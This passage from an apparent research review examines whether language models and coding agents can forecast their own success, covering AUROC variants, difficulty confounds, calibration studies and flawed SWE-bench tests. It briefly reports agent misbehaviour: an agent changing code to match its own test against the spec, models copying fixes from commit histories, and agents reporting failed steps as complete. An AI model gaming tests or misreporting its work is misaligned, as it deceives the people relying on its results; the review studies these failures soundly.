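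Agents that state their confidence at every step are harder to score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* lists three unrelated reasons why a step from a successful attempt might get a higher number than a step from a failed one. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the attempt may be near its end. The paper separates them with four versions of AUROC, which differ only in what they compare:

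- Pooled AUROC compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed attempt.
- Between-task AUROC replaces each step's confidence with the average confidence for its task. It measures whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it tends to solve.
- Within-task AUROC compares successful attempts with failed attempts at the same task, so task difficulty can't help. The paper calculates it for each task that has both outcomes and averages over those tasks.
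- Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares only steps with the same number in attempts at the same task, such as step 5 with step 5. What remains is the agent's ability to tell how this particular attempt will end.

For an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent doing household chores in a text-based simulation, the four values over all steps were 0.740, 0.884, 0.651 and 0.633. The agent was good at telling tasks apart and much weaker at telling attempts apart. (Training it on outcomes mainly sharpened its ranking of tasks.)

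A formula that used no information about the agent and scored earlier steps higher than later ones reached a pooled AUROC of 0.817, better than the agent's own confidence. The formula works because successful and failed attempts differ in length. If failed attempts run longer, most late steps belong to failures. Over the first three steps alone, the formula's AUROC fell to 0.499 while the agent's confidence still scored 0.689, so the AUROC over early steps is better evidence of foresight than the pooled one.

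Confidence is also easier to get right near the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence agents stated at their final step, across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Final-step confidence is useful for reviewing finished work, but this score doesn't measure how well agents forecast success before they start.

### How far task difficulty alone can go

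*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the published success at predicting agents' failures comes from recognising hard tasks. In one example, the same agent attempts two tasks from the Django project ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success, and every attempt at the second 10%, uses no information about the individual attempts.

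Ten successes and ten failures make 100 success-failure pairs. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the reverse is true, and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18 pairs, both attempts come from the same task, so they tie and count half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the within-task AUROC is 0.5.

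In general,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}} ,$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same model, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs. With two tasks, $w$ is 0.18. In the benchmark data it was below 0.0007, so more than 99.93% of the comparisons say nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

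The researchers used public records of agents attempting the same tasks repeatedly. The largest contains 80,036 attempts at software tasks by three Llama 3 models. The table shows the results for a predictor trained on the first few turns of an attempt. The last row is a "difficulty oracle", which uses how often the model failed in its other attempts at the task but no information from the current one.

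| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Published predictors often report pooled AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so difficulty alone could in principle account for them. The oracle has an advantage, though, because it uses other attempts at the same task, and a new task has none. A predictor that saw only the issue text and repository name got a pooled AUROC of just 0.60 on the same data.

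Richer descriptions of a task do much better. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified for tasks their predictor had never seen, using only static properties of the tasks and the agents' known ability. They borrowed a model from exam design,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta),$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's ability, $\beta$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. They estimated ability from the agent's results on other tasks, and difficulty from the issue text, the repository, the tests and the reference solution.

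Someone about to start a task doesn't have the reference solution. With features from the issue text alone, the AUROC was 0.786. Part of that score also comes from pooling strong and weak agents. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718. For a single agent, this baseline would give every task the same forecast and score 0.5. So we shouldn't hold one model's forecasts about itself to a standard of 0.841, but a study that pools many agents should beat a baseline of this kind.

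The same problem occurs in reasoning without tools. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens of a chain of thought whether the answer will be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled and 0.496 within problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a smaller drop for a score based on how certain the model was of its tokens, from 0.801 between questions to 0.583 within the same question. So an attempt can contain some information about its success beyond what the question provides, and Bulut doesn't deny this.

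For agents, that information seems to come late and depend on the model. In a second set of 67,074 attempts, all by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found within-task values between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns. Across 17 models in a third set, stronger models' failures were harder to predict (a correlation of −0.66).

They also replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget to measure how much each kind of prediction helps. With 2 million tokens, taking 500 tasks in turn solved 53. Ordering the tasks by another model's success rate on each, divided by the tokens the task used, solved about 167. The token counts came from the full record, which a real user wouldn't have at the start, so the true gain would probably be smaller. Stopping attempts that looked likely to fail didn't help. In their simulations, it began to help only at a within-task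 AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, while real early predictors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

An advance forecast that is the same for every attempt at a task has a within-task AUROC of 0.5 by definition. This is a problem only if someone uses the forecast, or its pooled AUROC, to argue that the agent will notice when an attempt is going wrong.

### How many tasks a test needs

Kaddour and colleagues tested each model on 100 tasks. The AUROC of the in-advance forecasts was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 to 0.78). Both results are compatible with guessing and with fairly good discrimination. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the width of the intervals would take about 400 tasks.

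The same 100 tasks are enough to judge the overall level of a model's forecasts. GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence was +0.35, and its Brier score implies a margin of error of about ±0.09. A small study can therefore show that a model is overconfident without showing whether its forecasts rank tasks better than chance.

Adding tasks makes a score more precise than repeating attempts at the same tasks does, because attempts at one task tend to end the same way. For the same reason, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks rather than single attempts. Within-task AUROC needs even more data, since it can only use tasks with both successes and failures. In the household simulation, only 20 of 128 tasks had both.

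### When the grader is wrong

All these measures assume that the grader is right. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and forecasts 50% on average, but the grader rejects one in five correct solutions. The measured success rate is then 40%, so the agent appears overconfident by 0.10 even though its average forecast was correct. A grader that accepts faulty solutions raises the measured success rate, which can hide real overconfidence. According to Ge and colleagues, coding benchmarks have both problems.

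Grading errors also affect AUROC. In the ten-task example, suppose the model had actually solved the task that was forecast at 0.9 and marked as failed. Correcting that grade lowers the overconfidence from 0.45 to 0.35 and raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83. Random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so a model may discriminate better than its AUROC indicates. Errors concentrated on certain kinds of task could raise or lower AUROC.

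Some attempts end before they can be graded. Raghu and colleagues found that 145 of 308 usable attempts on a simulated shopping site hit the step limit before there was an outcome. These attempts were about three times as long as the completed ones, which suggests the tasks were harder, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Excluding the unfinished attempts would remove nearly half the data, and probably the harder tasks. If the forecast was about success within a fixed number of steps, these attempts should count as failures.

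### A checklist for published claims

- Find out what counted as success, including the number of attempts, the grader, and what happened to attempts that ran out of time or steps.
- Check what the model had seen when it gave the number. Confidence at the last step is not a forecast.
- Look for the mean forecast and the success rate side by side. Compare any Brier score with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate.
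- If the authors corrected the forecasts, make sure they fitted the correction on different tasks from the ones they report.
- Ask which pairs went into the AUROC. With one attempt per task, it can't show that an agent recognises a failing attempt.
- Look for a simple rival, such as a predictor that sees only the task description, the agent's average or the step number.
- Check the confidence interval and the number of successes and failures. A hundred tasks with 25 successes can't separate an AUROC of 0.60 from one of 0.65.
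- Be suspicious of checkpoints such as "25% of the way through". Nobody knows how long an attempt will be while it is running. In one reconstruction by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a checkpoint of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.57 after a fixed number of turns.

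## Forecasts on questions and short coding tasks

On a short task, a model writes its whole answer in one reply and gets no new information that could change its chances of success. Short tasks are therefore the simplest for comparing forecasts with results. Researchers have done so with small programming problems, trivia, exam questions and rough drawings.

### Short Python problems

Barkan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems, using the prompts described earlier. They turned off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1.

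Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the prompt's warning about costly mistakes. Most models still ranked the problems better than chance.

Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by general capability, measured as the average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and exam questions. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. Each family had only a few models, so the Claude trend could be partly due to chance.

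Some of the ranking ability may come from recognizing which problems are hard for all models. Before adding GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, Barkan and colleagues counted 271 problems that every model solved and 193 that none did. On these problems, about two fifths of the benchmark, a model can forecast perfectly without knowing how it differs from other models.

### What a habitual "80%" would produce

Models may say "80%" out of habit. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports a similar pattern on 2,487 medical exam questions. All the models typically stated a confidence above 80, in multiples of 5, whether their answers were right or wrong. Typical values ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. The models gave these numbers for answers they had already chosen, but the same habit could easily affect forecasts made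 before answering.

A model that always forecasts 80% has an overconfidence of 0.80 minus its success rate. Its overconfidence is +0.50 if it solves 30% of the problems, while a better model that makes the same forecast and solves 60% has an overconfidence of +0.20. Overconfidence therefore falls as models improve at the task, even if they become no better at judging their own ability. This could explain the falling overconfidence of the Claude models, but not the AUROC results, because a constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5 at any success rate.

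A nearly constant forecast can do a little better. Suppose a model says 80% almost every time but drops to 60% when a problem looks hard. If it gives the lower number to a share $a$ of the problems it fails and a share $b$ of those it solves, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

With $a = 20\%$ and $b = 5\%$, the AUROC is 0.575. An AUROC of 0.6 requires a difference of only 20 percentage points between $a$ and $b$. Values in this range rule out a model that gives the same forecast every time, but they are compatible with one that forecasts 80% most of the time and occasionally gives a lower forecast for a difficult problem.

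There are other ways to check for habit. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness a model's confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, and $I$ is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 for any constant forecast, even a perfectly calibrated one. In that study of factual questions, the least accurate model had the highest ratio.

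*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses a tougher test, which compares a model's score for predicting numbers about its own behaviour with the score of a dummy predictor that always gives the true average. The ten forecasts used earlier to illustrate scoring ranked the tasks better than chance, but they would fail this test because their average was so far from the actual success rate.

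### Predicting the score on a whole test

A model can also forecast its total score. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to do this on three tests:

- recognising 20 quick sketches, as in the game Pictionary
- answering 22 trivia questions, each asking whether a number was above or below a given value
- answering 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had the higher grades.

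Participants first completed a practice round of three to five items and learned the correct answers. They then forecast their score, took the test and estimated their score again. Between 110 and 164 people took each test. Each chatbot took the sketch test 30 times and the other tests 100 times. The table shows the averages as percentages of the maximum score.

| Test | Participant | Forecast before | Actual score | Estimate after |
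|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| | GPT-4 | 66 | 63 | 80 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50 | 5 | 72 |
| Trivia | People | 51 | 52 | 44 |
| | GPT-4o | 78 | 63 | 78 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67 | 45 | 75 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64 | 73 | 68 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 67 | 60 | 62 |
| University | People | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| | GPT-4o | 76 | 54 | 76 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 56 | 67 |
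| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63 | 64 | 68 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60 | 47 | 58 |

Eight of the ten chatbot forecasts were too high. The exceptions came from the two Sonnet models, and Sonnet 3.7's forecast was only one point off. Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o each gave nearly the same forecast on both tests, and Sonnet 3.5's was nine points too low on the trivia test. A model that gave a habitual number regardless of the test would produce this pattern, and its forecast would sometimes be right by luck. On the trivia test, the chatbot with the best score gave the lowest forecast.

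Gemini's overconfidence on the sketches is harder to justify. It recognised about one sketch in 20 on the test, so it had probably failed most of the practice sketches too, and it had seen the correct answers to those. It still predicted that it would get half of the test sketches right, and afterwards it estimated that it had got almost three quarters right.

The ChatGPT and Gemini models gave higher estimates after every test than before it, though GPT-4o's rose only slightly. People lowered theirs each time, and after the trivia test their estimates were below the 50% expected from guessing.

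People's average forecast on the trivia test was very close to their average score because individual errors cancelled out. A typical person was off by 3.5 questions out of 22, compared with 2.2 for Sonnet, 2.5 for Haiku, 3.4 for GPT-4o and 4.9 for Gemini. Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots judge their own performance about as accurately as people do. The 100 repetitions make each chatbot's average more precise, but they all use the same 22 questions, so another set of trivia could give different results.

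Forecasting a total score doesn't show whether a model can tell which questions it will get right. Cash and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, but only after they had given it. The chatbots' confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the sketches, 0.48 to 0.65 on the trivia and 0.52 to 0.58 on the university questions. For people's confidence, the AUROC was 0.79, 0.50 and 0.52, respectively. Barkan and colleagues describe the values they found for code as comparable.

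A forecaster can also predict an overall score without seeing any of the questions. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a model receives a description of a benchmark and the name of the model being tested, and predicts that model's score from 0 to 100. The forecaster and the tested model can be different, so an accurate prediction wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

### Whether forecasts follow difficulty

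If forecasts are only a habit, they should stay the same when the questions get harder. Xu, Wen and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) with multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. They showed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B ten questions at a time and asked each model how many it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt.

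They also tried GPT-4o on two sets of 100 open-ended questions. On the easier set, it forecast 75% and got 74% right. On SimpleQA, which is much harder, it forecast 25% and got 36% right. When GPT-4o answered the questions first and then estimated how many it had got right, it said 78% on both sets. So the habitual number did appear, but only after the model had answered. (The paper also gives an ECE of 6 points for the SimpleQA forecasts, which is impossible with a gap of 11 points, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The contrast between 25% and 78% is too large for that to matter much.)

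The multiple-choice results suggest the same conclusion. The mean forecast can't differ from the success rate by more than the ECE, so the published success rate and ECE limit what the mean forecast could have been. For example, GPT-4o answered 94.5% of the high school biology questions correctly with an ECE of 6.1 points, so its mean forecast must have been at least 88.4%. The table gives the limits for an easy and a hard subject.

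| Model | High school biology: success rate | Mean forecast at least | Expert physics: success rate | Mean forecast at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 88.4% | 41.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.4% | 77.1% | 26.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.4% | 78.1% | 34.4% | 51.1% |

Each model's forecast fell by at least 26 points between the two subjects, while its success rate fell by 53 to 62 points. Xu and colleagues describe the confidence of Claude and Llama as fairly flat, as if each had a "standard" level. That description fits the confidence the models stated with their answers, which could have been as high as 82% to 85% even on expert physics, but it doesn't fit the forecasts they made before answering.

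Asking for a forecast before the models answered also improved calibration overall. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, the ECE of the forecasts was 13 to 15 points. When the models answered ten questions and then estimated their score, the ECE was 18 points for GPT-4o, 25 for Llama and 39 for Claude. These averages come from the paper's individual results. Its column of averages swaps GPT-4o and Claude, so the 58% improvement over the standard method that it reports for GPT-4o is Claude's. The gain was on the harder questions. On easy ones, forecasts could be too low. Llama's forecasts on college biology had an ECE of 17.1 points, compared with 1.4 when it stated its confidence along with each answer.

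People also tend to overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, but their estimates follow difficulty more closely than the models' do. Xu and colleagues also found that a model became more confident when told to play an expert and less confident when told to play a layman, though its accuracy hardly changed.

### Newer models and other models' results

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to rate their chance of success from 0 to 1 on reasoning problems involving text, code and images. The prompt forbade any calculation or partial answer before the rating. Problems with higher ratings had higher success rates. For one model, the expected calibration error was 0.13 for ratings given before solving and 0.11 for ratings given after.

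These ratings contain some information, but the test used only 100 problems per model. Cao and colleagues count an AUROC of 0.60 as good enough, which a model could reach by occasionally giving a lower rating than usual. Mixing text, code and images can also inflate the AUROC, as any mixture of easy and hard question sets can.

An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than guessing. The models stated their confidence along with their answers, so these scores don't measure forecasts, but forecasts could be similarly uneven across subjects.

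A model that ranks questions well by its chance of answering them correctly may still have little information specific to itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), models predicted from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's results better than Llama did. Qwen also answered more of the exam questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%), so knowing the subject may have helped more than being the model whose results were predicted. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) also found that a model's difficulty estimates predicted another model's performance about as well as its own.

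An example from Zeng and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a problem was to call at least one function from a list of common Python built-ins. Its forecast was 92%, with the explanation that most solutions use `max`. Only one of its five solutions called any function on the list, so the forecast was wrong about the model's own code, although it was a reasonable guess about how programmers usually solve the problem.

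## Forecasts by agents on long software tasks

An agent repairing software gains information as it reads files, runs code and gets error messages, so researchers can ask it to estimate its chance of success at several points and check whether the estimates improve. Two studies have done this with issues from real software projects. In both, the agents were far too confident at the start, and nearly all of them still were after finishing the work.

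### Estimates before the work begins

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires larger code changes than SWE-bench Verified. Its solutions change an average of 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks in runs that could last about 15 minutes. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before each attempt, with read-only access to the code, and again afterwards, when it could also read the finished patch.

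The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the two models that have them.

| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast | Overconfidence (points) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | +35 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | +77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | +37 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

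Gemini forecast near-certain success on almost every task, so its forecasts could hardly rank them. Its Brier score was 0.77, and always forecasting 100% would have scored 0.78. The other two models varied their forecasts, but as noted earlier, their intervals are too wide to rule out guessing.

Checking one model's forecast against the others' wouldn't have helped. On 87% of the tasks, all three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50%, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models agreed so often mainly because they nearly always predicted success.

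Barkan and colleagues tested ten configurations, five with OpenAI models and five with Claude models, on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The limit of 70 tool calls per task was rarely a constraint. The agents gave their first estimate after one call, so it was almost but not quite a forecast made in advance. The prompt warned the agents that a task might be extremely difficult or impossible, but all ten configurations still overestimated their success.

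### Reviewing the finished patch

In Kaddour's study, AUROC was 2 to 9 points lower after the attempt than before it for all three models, even though a finished patch should make success easier to judge. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. If the two kinds of estimate were equally good, the earlier one would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight. The results are therefore weak evidence that seeing the patch makes estimates worse, and better evidence that it doesn't help much.

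Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is, as in the earlier qutebrowser example, where the estimate rose from 45% to 82% for a patch that failed. Another likely reason is that the reviewer, like the forecaster, had read-only access, so it had to judge the patch without running the tests. An agent that could run them might do much better.

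On a subset of 25 tasks, both reviewers rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini by 19, so they weren't simply favouring their own model's work. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Kaddour and colleagues tried to make reviewers more critical by telling them to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points.

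| Model | Overconfidence, standard review | Overconfidence, bug-finding | ECE, standard review | ECE, bug-finding | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +39 | +26 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +55 | +40 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +34 | +20 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

One task, from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, required search results to include a new identifier. The patch added one line to fetch the identifier from the database. The standard reviewer found this sensible and put the chance of success at 85%. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and noticed that the code building the search results would still leave the identifier out. It put the chance at 25%, and the patch failed.

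The prompt doesn't always work this well. For the broken authentication patch in the study's opening example, the bug-finding reviewer still estimated an 85% chance of success. With the prompt, the share of all failed patches rated 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%, so a team that automatically accepted patches with those ratings would still let through almost half of the bad ones. A bug-finding review also cost 52 cents, up from 23.

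The prompt only lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates overall, and Platt scaling, a statistical correction based on known results, did that better. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Estimates should fall more on bad patches, but these differences could be due to chance.

Combining the estimates from before and after the attempt shows again that estimates can rank tasks better while being more overconfident. Taking the higher of the two estimates gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the worst overconfidence (+44 and +46 points). Taking the lower one reduced overconfidence but ranked the tasks worse.

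### How confidence changes during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also showed the observing agent each attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps and asked how likely the attempt was to succeed.

| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
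| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Every model became less confident as the work went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. This brought the estimates closer to the success rate, but confidence fell in successful and failed attempts alike, and the average confidence for the two groups stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

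Claude's average estimate at the 75% mark was only 17%, so most rules for stopping attempts with low estimates would have stopped a large share of all attempts. These rules would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed about as often as those that were going to fail. Gemini is a possible exception because its AUROC rose to 0.64, but the fall in its confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

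In Barkan's study, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten configurations, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. If an agent finished early, the researchers used its last estimate for the remaining steps, so the rise in overconfidence can't be an effect of tasks dropping out of the average.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence increased faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. For example, suppose a model starts at 70% confidence on every task. After ten calls, it might be at 90% on the tasks it will solve and 75% on the others. If it has reached 90% on all of them after fifty calls, its confidence no longer distinguishes the two groups.

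The OpenAI models mostly did better, with AUROC rising step by step for all of them except GPT-5.1 with reasoning on. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, confidence in the submitted result had a significantly higher AUROC than the first estimate. Several Sonnet models also recovered when they had to reflect on their submissions. The four configurations with reasoning forecast no better than the rest.

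### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably who gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues ask the agent doing the work. It has already chosen an approach, and much of the evidence it sees afterwards comes from checks it also chose. If it has misunderstood the issue, its tests are likely to reflect the same misunderstanding, so they pass and its confidence rises.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes cases like this among newer agents. While building an email server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written itself, even though the standard that specified the correct order was in its workspace.

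Kaddour and colleagues get their forecasts from an observer that didn't choose the agent's approach. They give the observer an unfinished record of the attempt and instruct it to consider whether the agent has found the root cause and whether there are signs of confusion. A longer record probably contains more failed commands and abandoned ideas, so an observer looking for trouble will find more of it late in the attempt, even if the agent has recovered.

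The estimates also depend heavily on what the observer sees. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 47% after reading three quarters of an attempt, but 73% after reading only the finished patch, which doesn't show the mistakes made while producing it.

But the agent's role can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was doing the work itself and still became less confident. The studies also share no models, and their tasks differ. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks, while the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro also cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. To settle the question, researchers would need to have the working agent and an observer rate the same attempts at the same moments.

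*Last Step Matters* found a third pattern by comparing the confidence agents state at their final step with their average over the first 70% of the attempt. Confidence rose by 15 points in successful attempts and fell by 6 in failed ones, and the two groups separated in this way in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper attributes this to agents repeatedly switching approaches, so that their early confidence is about an approach they may soon abandon. This fits the Sonnet models' recovery after submission. It would also mean that estimates from the middle of an attempt are a poor basis for stopping it, whether they drift up or down.

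### When the tests reject correct fixes

Both studies count an attempt as a failure if it fails the benchmark's tests. Both benchmarks contain many tests that reject correct fixes, which makes agents look more overconfident than they are.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

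- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One set of tests for the Python tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

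About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. o3 consistently passes the tests for the other 362 tasks, so those tests can't be impossible to pass. If the audit found nearly all the flaws of this kind, they could have lowered the success rates in Barkan's study by at most about 16 percentage points.

The audit also found that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks, so the models must have seen those tasks in training. When GPT-5.2 worked on a task from the web framework Django, its chain of thought included a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't mention, along with the Django version that introduced it. Unlike the previous problem, this memory raises the success rate on the benchmark, so agents would look less overconfident there than on new software.

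In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark Kaddour and colleagues used. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a panel of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, made less than five months earlier.

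The table shows how much this could matter for Kaddour's results by comparing each model's mean forecast with three versions of its success rate. All figures except the measured ones were calculated for this comparison and don't come from either source.

| Model | Mean forecast | Measured success rate | If no broken task was passed, rate on sound tasks | With 30 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
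| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% (gap +35) | 50% (gap +20) | 65% (gap +5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% (gap +77) | 31% (gap +68) | 52% (gap +47) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% (gap +37) | 39% (gap +25) | 57% (gap +7) |

The last column is an extreme bound. It assumes that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, that the agent solved every one, and that the tests rejected all 30 solutions. The gap then nearly closes for GPT and Claude, but Gemini is still overconfident by 47 points. Agents that passed about a third of the tasks or fewer are unlikely to have solved all the broken ones.

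The fourth column is more plausible. It also assumes that the agents passed none of the broken tasks, but it excludes those tasks and calculates the success rate on the other 70. It leaves the forecasts unchanged, which assumes that the models were equally confident about sound and broken tasks. All three models remain overconfident by at least 20 points.

Even that is probably too generous to the models. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks has reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could get above 70%, so models evidently pass many of the broken ones. Some may have done so by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*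 reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Weak tests and cheating both raise the measured success rate, which hides overconfidence.

Faulty tests also make it harder to measure how well a model ranks tasks, but the effect here is small. If GPT-5.2-Codex solved half of the broken tasks, as in the fourth column, and its forecasts for them were like those for its other successes, its true AUROC would be about 0.66 instead of 0.62.

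The purpose of a forecast also affects whether a wrong grade excuses its error. A developer wants to know whether the fix will work, so a faulty test is just a measurement error. But someone predicting a benchmark score needs the probability that the tests will pass, so a good forecaster would lower its estimate because the tests may be unreasonable.

### The newest models

The models in both studies are several generations old, so their overconfidence may not extend to current models. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved 80% of the tasks but still forecast an average success rate of 70% would be underconfident.

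The closest evidence on the newest models comes from Multi-step SWE, but it covers what agents report after the work rather than what they forecast. In this benchmark, an agent works on one piece of software over 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a program through successive versions of a language. It has two to four hours for each step and continues from its own earlier code. Zeng, Liu and Lin classified 2,157 of the reports that nine models wrote at the end of a step.

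The agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem in 52% of the steps that failed and 73% of the steps that passed. If we treat such a report as a high estimate and anything else as a low one, the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.73 − 0.52)/2, or about 0.61. That is close to the values Kaddour and colleagues found for forecasts, but mixing strong and weak models probably inflates it.

The models differ a great deal, as the table shows.

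| Model | Share of all steps that failed | Share that failed after a report of completion with no problem |
|---|---|---|
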